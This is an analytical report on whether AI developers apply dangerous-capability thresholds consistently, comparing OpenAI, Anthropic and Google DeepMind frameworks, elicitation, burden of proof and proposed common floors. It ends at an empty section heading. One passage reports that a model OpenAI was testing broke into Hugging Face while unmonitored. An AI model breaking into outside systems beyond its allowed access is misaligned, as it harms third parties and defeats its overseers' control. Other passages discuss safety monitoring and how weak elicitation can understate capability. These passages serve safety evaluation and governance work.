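# Do AI developers apply safety thresholds consistently to similar models?

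## What a safety threshold is and what applying it consistently means

Companies that build the most capable AI models each publish a safety framework, a document that sets out rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. The main rule is usually a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer says it will add safeguards or restrict the model. The developer tests each new model and records a determination, which is its decision that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the tests are inconclusive. Developers usually publish the determination in the system card, the report released with a model.

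Each developer sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests itself and decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. Two developers with similar models may therefore announce different results, and a reader who sees only the announcements cannot tell whether the models differed or the developers used different thresholds, tests or judgment.

The first safety framework dates from September 2023, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such frameworks, lists twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them contain capability thresholds.

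The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, compares other kinds of threshold. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, because a small model can be harmful and a large one harmless. A limit on risk itself, stated as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of damage, comes closest to what society cares about, but developers lack the data to estimate it well. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, and most frameworks use them.

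A case from 2026 illustrates all the parts of a safety threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, regardless of any plans for release. In early August, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, Astra, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber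 actions, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

### From the wording to the safeguards

A developer goes through several steps to turn a threshold written in its framework into safeguards on a model, and two developers can make different choices at any step.

Developers can word their thresholds for the same risk differently. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the harm a model would add, while OpenAI defines its own by what the model can do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

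A developer can't test a threshold's wording directly, so it picks an indicator, a test result that stands in for the dangerous ability. For cyberattacks, this may be a model's progress through a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to attack. Anterola and colleagues rely on a 32-step range as the best public proxy, but they warn that success on it doesn't directly estimate success in real crime. For biological weapons, there are more indicators to choose from. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR describes them, included trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks in automating the acquisition of a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions. A model could do well on the benchmark but give novices little help in the trials. Two developers would then disagree about the model if one relied mainly on the benchmark and the other on the trials,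 even though both had read their own thresholds correctly.

The indicator needs a cut-off score. Suppose two developers use the same 32-step range. One counts the threshold as reached if the model completes the attack at least once in ten attempts, and the other requires at least five completions. A model that succeeds three times reaches the first developer's threshold but not the second's. Few frameworks set a numerical cut-off in advance. METR names xAI and Magic as the companies that, unlike most others, put heavy weight on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative so that they stay flexible across models and contexts.

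A model's test score depends on elicitation, the effort made to draw out its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. A model that gets stuck halfway through a cyber range may finish it with better tools or ten times the computing budget. In seven of the twelve frameworks, developers say they intend to elicit full capability. Outsiders find it hard to check how thoroughly they have done so, since companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests.

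People judge the test results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Two such groups given identical scores could still disagree, for instance about whether a model that falls just short of a threshold when tested on a tight computing budget should count as below it. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a threshold has been crossed among the questions its members have not yet answered.

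Finally, crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, which may be much more demanding at one company than at another. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. These consequences can also influence a developer's judgement of whether a model has crossed the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI now requires monitoring on its most capable training runs that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. A developer facing that cost has a motive to judge that the evidence falls just short of a crossing, though the motive is much weaker if it would have installed the monitoring anyway.

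### Ruling a model in and ruling it out

A developer rules a model in when the evidence shows that it is over the threshold, and rules it out when the evidence shows that it is under. Because test results have a margin of error, failing to show one does not prove the other. For example, if the threshold is 60 and a model scores 58, give or take 6, its true value could be anywhere from 52 to 64, so the developer can't rule it in or out.

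When the evidence can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the decision depends on the developer's burden of proof. A developer that requires proof of a crossing will not declare one. A more cautious developer will make a precautionary determination, which means treating the model as over the threshold because it can't rule that out. If the threshold is $t$ and the margin of error is $e$, the first developer starts declaring crossings at estimates of $t+e$ and the second at $t-e$. These points differ by $2e$, even if the two developers' frameworks are worded identically.

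The margin depends on how much testing a developer does. Limited testing widens the margin and leads to an earlier declaration under the precautionary convention, but it delays the declaration under the convention that demands proof. That delay is a worrying property in a safety rule.

This makes it harder to count the models that have crossed a threshold. In August the trade news site IT Brief quoted OpenAI's explanation that its evaluations of Astra were preliminary and that the model performed too well for the company to rule out the Critical level. A tally of Critical models on that day would have had to list Astra as "not ruled out", and a tally twenty-five days later would have listed it as over the threshold. Astra's status was resolved, but some precautionary determinations may stand indefinitely, because a developer that has already paid for the safeguards has less reason to pay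 for the tests that would settle the question. The models involved could be well below the threshold or well above it. An auditor has to record these cases separately, since adding them to the confirmed crossings makes a cautious developer look as if it had built more dangerous models than its rivals, while leaving them out makes it look lax.

### A definition of consistency

Assume for the moment that everyone's models can be placed on one scale of capability in a given domain, such as cyberattacks. Developer $d$ tests model $m$ and arrives at an estimate $\hat{c}_{d,m}$ of its capability. It declares a crossing when

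$$\hat{c}_{d,m} \ge t_d .$$

The number $t_d$ is the developer's applied threshold, the level at which it starts to declare crossings in practice, which may differ from the written threshold in its framework. Developers are consistent when they all have the same $t_d$. How a developer handles doubt also affects $t_d$. If two developers have the same written threshold, the more cautious one has the lower applied threshold.

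A common scale for comparing models cannot be taken for granted. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared safety standards, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, as the main yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, and outsiders cannot verify figures from OpenAI's internal code. Perplexity also measures general ability, while a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons concerns narrower abilities.

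People who ask whether developers are consistent may have any of three questions in mind:

- **Same rule:** do the developers have the same $t_d$?
- **Same measurement:** would their tests produce the same estimate for the same model?
- **Same decision:** do models of equal capability receive the same determination?

The answers can come apart. The table shows three invented developers, each of which has a model whose true capability is 62.

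| Developer | Applied threshold | Tests understate capability by | Estimate for its model | Declares a crossing? | True capability at which it starts to declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 62 | Yes | 60 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 57 | No | 65 |
| C | 55 | 5 | 57 | Yes | 60 |

A and B have the same threshold but reach different decisions because B's weak elicitation misses five points of capability. C's tests are also weak, but its stricter threshold exactly offsets this, so it always reaches the same decision as A. In general, a developer with threshold $t_d$ whose tests understate capability by $u_d$ starts to declare crossings when true capability reaches $t_d + u_d$. An auditor who sees only the developer's decisions can infer only that sum, and needs information about the tests to tell a lax threshold from lax testing.

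The same definition applies to evaluators. An evaluator is whoever runs the test, whether the developer, a government institute or an independent organisation. When several evaluators test the same version of a model, its capability is the same for all of them, so any disagreement must come from the measurement or the rule.

It also applies to one developer at different dates, where consistency means that $t_d$ has not changed. OpenAI placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and later placed Astra at Critical. That difference is informative as long as "Critical" kept the same meaning. However, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company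 was building. Developers ought to revise their rules when they learn something, but anyone who compares determinations from before and after a revision has to check first whether the threshold changed.

Applying a threshold consistently does not make it correct. If serious danger begins at 45 and every developer applies a threshold of 60, they are consistent, but they all act too late. Shared measurement errors would have the same effect. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and by Constantin's account, Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what it could do. If all developers underestimated their models by the same amount, their determinations would be consistent but wrong. A developer can also be inconsistent with its peers because it is the only one with the right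 threshold.

### Why consistency matters and which differences are legitimate

The main worry is competition. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, the others come under pressure to match it. The developers' documents they quote partly support this. Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem, and Google DeepMind writes that its framework protects society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic's chief executive is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a careful company can raise its rivals' standards, because recruits and customers reward good practice and competitors then copy it. This works only if outsiders can compare companies' determinations, since otherwise they can't tell which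 company to reward.

Developers' thresholds matter more now that legislators have built on their frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and to comply with it. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Californian law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars in damage, but the developer decides what level of capability would make one feasible. Two companies can therefore have very different thresholds and both comply with the law.

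Some differences between developers are defensible all the same. How much harm a model does depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues express this with a multiplier:

$$E[H_{\text{AI},r}] = s_r \times E[H_{\text{AI}}]$$

Here $E[H_{\text{AI}}]$ is the expected harm if the developer offers the model to the public through an online interface, and the multiplier $s_r$ adjusts it for release condition $r$. The multiplier is 1 for public access, lower if the developer vets its users, and possibly above 1 if it publishes the model's weights, which anyone can then copy and strip of their safety training. Two developers with the same tolerance for harm can therefore have different capability thresholds. If both tolerate at most $1 billion of added harm a year, and the multipliers are, for illustration, 2 for open weights and 0.5 for vetted access, the developer that publishes weights must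 act once its model would do $500 million of harm a year under public access. The developer that vets its users can wait until that figure is $2 billion.

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may be dangerous *absent mitigation measures*, and the Frontier Model Forum explains capability thresholds in the same way. On that reading, limiting access to vetted users is a safeguard, and a developer should consider it only after determining whether the model has reached the threshold. Otherwise, the developer can use the safeguards it intends to apply as grounds for saying that the model never reached the level that calls for them. This argument is persuasive for determinations about capability, which should come out the same however the developer plans to release the model. Developers may still choose different safeguards after making the determination.

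Consistency also does not require identical tests. According to Diario TI's summary, OpenAI's November proposal calls for standards that allow different technical approaches and bind everyone equally. Two developers can use different indicators and still arrive at the same $t_d$. Anterola and colleagues ask for less than equal thresholds. They propose a common minimum with a shared measurement procedure, and any company may be stricter. In the notation above, this means $t_d \le t^*$ for every developer, where $t^*$ is the laxest threshold allowed. That is enough for a regulator concerned about the race to the bottom, but someone who wants to learn from two determinations which of two models is more dangerous needs to know each developer's actual threshold.

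## How developers' written thresholds differ and how to put them on one scale

An audit starts with the written threshold because it is public, while the applied threshold $t_d$ is hard to observe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for helping people make biological weapons and for speeding up AI research and development (AI R&D). OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks. The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about.

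| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February and April 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | *High:* gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | *CB-1:* significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale |
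| Biology, upper level | *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle without human help | *CB-2:* significantly helps threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to make and use weapons that could do damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | None |
| Cyber, lower level | *High:* removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | None | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale |
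| Cyber, upper level | *Critical:* develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | None | None |
| AI R&D | Delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress runs at double the rate expected without AI's contribution, plausibly because of automated research | Progress accelerates substantially from historical rates because developers use the model |

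Parts of the table may already be out of date. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI R&D and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy, but it does not list a cyber threshold. The policy used to describe sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk for which the right threshold was still unclear. Anthropic dropped that category in February 2026 without deciding what the threshold should be. As of July, it still tested its models' cyber abilities, but it had not committed to adding safeguards in response to any result.

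OpenAI's rules are also changing under a rewrite that the company announced in August. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes the protections it uses when it trains a model, when employees work with it and when the public gets access. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels that month, when NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that it had rated the new model Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company maintains for its legal duties, warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. An auditor therefore has to note both the document and the version that a determination refers to.

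### Where the wordings diverge

OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern ability and Google DeepMind's concern added harm, so they require different evidence. Tests can show whether a model fits OpenAI's description. To apply Google DeepMind's, someone must also estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would do. If software makers learned to patch flaws within hours, expected harm would fall, and an unchanged model could drop below Google DeepMind's threshold while remaining at OpenAI's High. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless judge that High and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm and that a common version is achievable. They do not think so for OpenAI's Critical level, which has no counterpart at the other two companies.

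Thresholds for uplift, the improvement in a person's success when a model helps, also need a baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. These baselines sound similar but diverge over time, because tools other than generative AI keep improving after 2021. Suppose 4% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 6% with today's tools excluding generative AI, and 12% with the new model. The model triples success on the first baseline and doubles it on the second, so two developers who had run the same trial and used the same cut-off of 2.5 times would disagree about whether the model crossed it. A third developer might compare its model with everything now on the market, including rival models. If 10% of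 novices succeed with those, it would report an uplift of only 1.2 times.

OpenAI's fixed baseline year keeps results from different years comparable, but it is harder to recreate each year because ordinary search engines now include generative AI.

The biology thresholds differ in whom the model helps. OpenAI refers to novices and Anthropic to people with basic technical backgrounds, which it elsewhere illustrates with undergraduate science degrees. Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources. Anterola and colleagues treat all three as a novice with basic scientific training and conclude that the lower biology thresholds largely agree, though they call the agreement "only textual" and would rather rely on a shared measurement. But limited resources don't imply limited expertise. An experienced virologist with no money fits Google DeepMind's description but not OpenAI's,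 and a trial on students would reveal little about how much a model helps her.

None of the three companies puts a number on the size of the effect in its biology or cyber thresholds. They use the words "meaningful", "significantly", "sufficient" and "severe" instead. Anthropic acknowledged the vagueness of such wording in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, writing of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". It also said that the wording of CB-2, taken at face value, would cover Opus 4.7 and "many models already". Anthropic nevertheless determined that Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2, because so literal a reading missed the risk its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the text. By Anthropic's own account, an auditor who relied on the written threshold in April 2026 would have misjudged where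 the company set it in practice.

Paraphrase can also make a threshold less precise. In 2025 OpenAI defined the first route to Critical in cybersecurity as developing working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It later declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached this level, and described the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This description leaves out the severity levels and the requirement that the systems be critical. It was probably meant as a plain-language summary, but a model could meet it without meeting the 2025 definition.

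Companies also differ in how much they specify before testing. Anthropic's April 2026 policy no longer names the evaluations that would indicate that a model has crossed the biology threshold. Instead, it calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. This takes the cautious approach of putting the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is below the threshold, but it also means the developer chooses the evidence after seeing the results.

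Meta and xAI use other kinds of thresholds. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest level for models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic attack, so a model that gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere would not reach it. xAI, which METR singled out for its reliance on benchmarks, set a limit in August 2025 that its models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons. This applies to models with their safeguards switched on, so a very capable model that reliably refused would stay within the limit, even though it could count as High under a threshold that measures ability alone.

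To compare two thresholds, an auditor can rewrite both in the same form: who gets help, with what task, compared with what baseline, by how much, and with or without safeguards. OpenAI's lower biology threshold covers help to novices with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021, but doesn't specify how much help. Google DeepMind's specifies the actor's resources and describes the added harm as severe, but gives no figure. The system cards may show how a developer interpreted an unspecified element in practice. Two developers that left the same element unspecified may well have interpreted it differently.

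### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' rules depend partly on what their competitors do. In its 2025 update, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Anterola and colleagues add that OpenAI also takes other companies into account by assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists.

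Measuring a model's risk relative to competitors' models makes some sense, because if attackers can already download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own gives up revenue and protects almost nobody. But total risk can grow if every developer does this. If ten developers each accept a model that adds no more than one percentage point to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, given what the others have released, that probability can rise by ten points without any of them breaking its own rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let the industry weaken its standards collectively.

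A fixed baseline guards against that slide. OpenAI measures uplift for its biology threshold against a 2021 baseline, before rivals' chatbots existed, so their release can't shrink the uplift it measures. The same is true of Google DeepMind, whose baseline is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biology determinations therefore stay comparable over time, even if its clause loosens the safeguards attached to them. Because of Meta's word "uniquely", however, each new rival model makes Meta's highest level harder to reach.

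### Two surveys of the frameworks

METR's survey recorded whether each of twelve frameworks contained a given element. Nine had capability thresholds, nine stated how often the company would evaluate its models, and all twelve had some accountability mechanism. The documents are therefore similar in structure, but the counts would be the same whether the nine sets of thresholds were identical or had nothing in common. METR also stressed that each policy is unique.

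Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is in practices that at least one competitor has already committed to.

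The imaginary company would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that covers how companies set their tolerance for risk and turn it into measurable triggers. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which suggests that no developer has written a well-specified threshold for others to copy.

Stelling and colleagues score companies on whether they have made a commitment in writing, not on whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company with a high score has documented more of its process, but its thresholds could still be laxer than those of a company that scored half as much.

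### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues try to overcome the differences in wording by translating the cyber thresholds into dollars of expected harm per year. For each type of attack $j$, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm done by each success:

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack. For the world without AI, they start from an estimated $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to the sabotage of national infrastructure.

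One of the ten is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals take over a network and demand payment to release it. The authors assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each, which gives $100 billion. They then add a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step cyber range in six of ten attempts. They assume that public access to it would lead to 10% more attacks of this type and that 60% of the extra attacks would succeed:

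$$5{,}000 \times 0.60 \times \$4\text{ million} = \$12\text{ billion}$$

The added harm across all ten types totals $67.9 billion a year. The authors compare this with $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophe. To bring the total down to that level, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Under the authors' assumptions about release conditions, the added harm would be $39.3 billion a year with ordinary safety filters and $0.32 billion with access limited to vetted customers.

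Few of these inputs come from data. The authors describe the parameter values as their own priors, chosen for illustration, and warn against using them in release decisions. They built the ten rows to add up to $500 billion and cite no source for the effect of the release conditions. Their 60% is a success rate on a simulated network. When they multiply separate estimates for each phase of such an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as much, and they do not resolve the discrepancy. They also set the value of AI to defenders at zero. Their damage figure is a yearly total over millions of mostly small incidents, whereas the legal figure of $1 billion applies to a single incident. Their one strong claim is that the added harm from public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion reference. This holds even if worldwide damage is only $100 billion, since the added harm is then $13.6 billion.

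Another limitation of the ransomware calculation is that it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attacks. If existing attackers also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

A larger problem with deriving a threshold this way is that most of the total doesn't depend on the ability in question. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other attacks that need little skill. By the same estimate, a model that never completed the cyber range would still add $49.9 billion, about fifty times the $1 billion reference. Models would therefore have crossed a threshold of $1 billion a year well before the first one finished the range. We can express OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds in the same unit, expected harm, but we can't work out either value from these inputs.

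### A floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards against cyberattacks if it completes the whole 32-step range at least some of the time, within 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). This minimum threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They chose it because no model released before 2026 had completed the range even once, and because a line between "never" and "sometimes" is easier to defend than one at, say, 5%. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have needed stronger safeguards in April 2026, although only OpenAI, of the two developers, had a cyber threshold.

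The rule needs its token limit because models do better on the range when they get more computation. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Two developers that ran the same range with different token budgets would in effect be using different thresholds.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model completes the range with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ attempts is

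$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the floor 40% of the time in ten attempts and 92% of the time in fifty. Under the proposal, evaluators would fix the number of attempts in advance so that they can't choose it to suit the result. The floor applies when the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This condition is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, but it doesn't, because the lower end of the specified interval (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero after even one success. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3%. To prevent one run from being decisive, the rule would have to require several completions or a lower end above some positive rate.

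The floor also does little to distinguish between the most capable models of late 2026. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September, far above the point at which a model first completes a range. Anterola and colleagues anticipate this problem and outline two higher steps, one for finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities and one for breaking into hardened targets without help, but they haven't set a cut-off for either.

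### Why biology has no floor yet

The same researchers tried the same method for biological weapons but did not produce a number. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, turning it into a stable weapon, delivering it and evading detection. The probability that the attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage, given success at the earlier stages.

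Today's language models help attackers most with planning, which depends on information. If an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 0.1% chance of completing every other step, the overall chance of success is 0.05%. A model that made planning perfect would double that to 0.1%, but success would still be very rare, and no further improvement in planning could raise it. The overall chance stays low because acquiring, stabilising and delivering the agent are mainly physical tasks or depend on laboratory skill.

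This only partly reassures the authors. An attacker who can try two independent routes to an agent, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 9.75% chance of obtaining it, so a calculation that includes only one route understates the danger. Automated laboratories and design tools are also turning some practical obstacles into problems that information can solve.

Calculating a threshold from the product requires an estimate for each stage, and nobody has reliable ones. Researchers can check their assumptions about cyberattacks against records of breaches, because cyberattacks happen constantly. Sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen, so experts can only estimate their frequency, success rate and harm hypothetically, with no record of past attacks to correct them.

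No available test fills the gap. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory problems, is hard enough to be useful but covers only part of the process. Leading models score about 52% on it, against 22% for experts. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much better people plan an attack with a model's help, cover nearly all of the process, but the company runs them privately on small groups and has published the results without confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The samples are too small to tell whether Opus 4.5's true factor is below 2 or above that of Opus 4.

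Anterola and colleagues describe the floor they would set if they had the data. It would apply, for example, when a model more than doubled the probability of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, with the improvement concentrated in acquisition, weaponisation and delivery. They limit it to those stages because, as in the example above, better planning alone can double a very small probability.

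### A floor for automated AI research

For AI R&D, the researchers look for the weakest rule that all three companies have implicitly accepted, rather than estimating harm. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate, which it explains as two years' worth of progress in one year. OpenAI's is five times the rate of 2024, sustained for "several months". To compare them, the researchers calculate how much progress each adds beyond the normal trend. A year at twice the normal rate adds one extra year's worth. At five times the normal rate, $m$ months add $4m/12$ years' worth, which equals one year when $m=3$. They therefore read "several months" as three and propose a floor of five times the normal rate for at least three months. Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to be compatible with this floor.

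A developer would measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. If $C_n$ is the score of its newest leading model, $C_{n-k}$ that of an earlier one released at least three months before, and $r_0$ the normal yearly gain, the model crosses the floor when

$$\frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}} \ge 5r_0 .$$

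The authors apply this to Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5's score from 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between two of the company's older models was 16.4 points a year. The newer rate is 2.7 times the older one, so the model stays well under the floor.

However, a ratio of 2.7 is above the factor of two in Anthropic's own threshold. That doesn't prove Anthropic crossed its threshold, because the company counts progress over a full year and requires that automated research plausibly explain much of it. But the floor is lax by comparison. To reach it, Anthropic would have had to gain about 20 points in three months, more than it had gained in almost a year between the two older models. A developer could progress at four times its normal rate indefinitely without crossing the floor, even though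 it would pass the equivalent of Anthropic's threshold within four months.

The data also have weaknesses, because the authors read the scores off a chart and Anthropic's version of the index uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's. The formula can't separate automation from other causes of faster progress, such as a sudden increase in computing power, and it measures gains the developer made before it had the new model to help with research. The authors still regard this as the floor closest to practical use, and it is the easiest of the three for an outsider to calculate.

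### Whether developers should share a minimum

OpenAI has argued for common standards from its own experience. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. This put it at some competitive disadvantage, and it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI believes shared rules would spare careful developers that disadvantage. Two months earlier, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) had called for common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents. A company that already pays for expensive safeguards gains if its rivals must pay for them too, but that interest doesn't make its argument wrong.

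The law also discourages precise thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Prosecutors can enforce a precise threshold much more easily than a promise to act on "significant" uplift. As long as each developer writes its own rules, only those that choose precise thresholds take on this added legal risk. A common minimum for all developers would remove that disadvantage.

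One argument for letting developers' thresholds differ is that the evidence is still uncertain. In biology, a number chosen today would be close to a guess, and it would be hard to remove once written into a standard. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. This is a good reason to wait in biology, but a weaker one in cybersecurity, where a common test exists and the proposed line marks an observable change in what models do. Still, nobody has shown that serious danger begins at that line rather than somewhat before or after it.

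Another worry is that companies with stricter thresholds would relax them to match the minimum. Anterola and colleagues reply that any company may stay above it. But they argue for a minimum on the grounds that competition pulls standards down, and if that is true, competition will pull them down to the minimum. The proposed AI R&D threshold illustrates the risk, because it is easier to stay under than Anthropic's existing one. A minimum limits how far standards can fall, but whether it improves on the present situation depends on how low it is.

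In cybersecurity, one objection to common thresholds is that the skill that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to defenders. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix, NDTV reported. A threshold that kept such models from everyone would delay the repairs. But a developer can restrict access to a model that crosses a threshold without banning it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber at its highest level and released it to a small group of vetted customers, which is roughly what a defender of common thresholds would recommend.

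Developers may find it harder to agree on a measure than on the principle. InfoCom reported that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity, the company's proposed measure, misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. The company has also left open how anyone would enforce shared limits. With a common test, a developer may prefer its model to fail at dangerous tasks, because success triggers costly safeguards, and it could cause that failure by giving the model poor tools or little time. A shared threshold would therefore need a shared test procedure, preferably run by someone other than the developer.

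Most of the objections concern where to set the threshold, and they apply much less to a common way of measuring. If every developer ran the same cyber range with the same token budget and number of attempts, and published the completion rate, each could keep its own threshold. Outsiders could then compare the completion rates at which different companies declared their thresholds crossed, even if those companies never agreed on what "significant" means.

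## How to decide that two models are similar

Anyone checking whether developers treat similar models alike needs to decide which models count as similar before looking at the determinations. Otherwise, there are so many benchmarks that an auditor can usually find one to support the conclusion they expected. For example, if two models with different determinations have matching coding scores but different maths scores, an auditor could cite the coding scores as evidence of inconsistency or the maths scores to justify the difference.

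The evidence of similarity also has to exclude the developers' determinations and anything that follows from them, such as extra safeguards or restricted access. If an auditor counts two models as similar because each developer gave its model its highest rating, the developers will appear to agree whatever the models can do. Since developers publish test scores and determinations in the same system card, one person could copy out the scores and pair the models before a second person looks up the determinations.

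### Training compute and release dates

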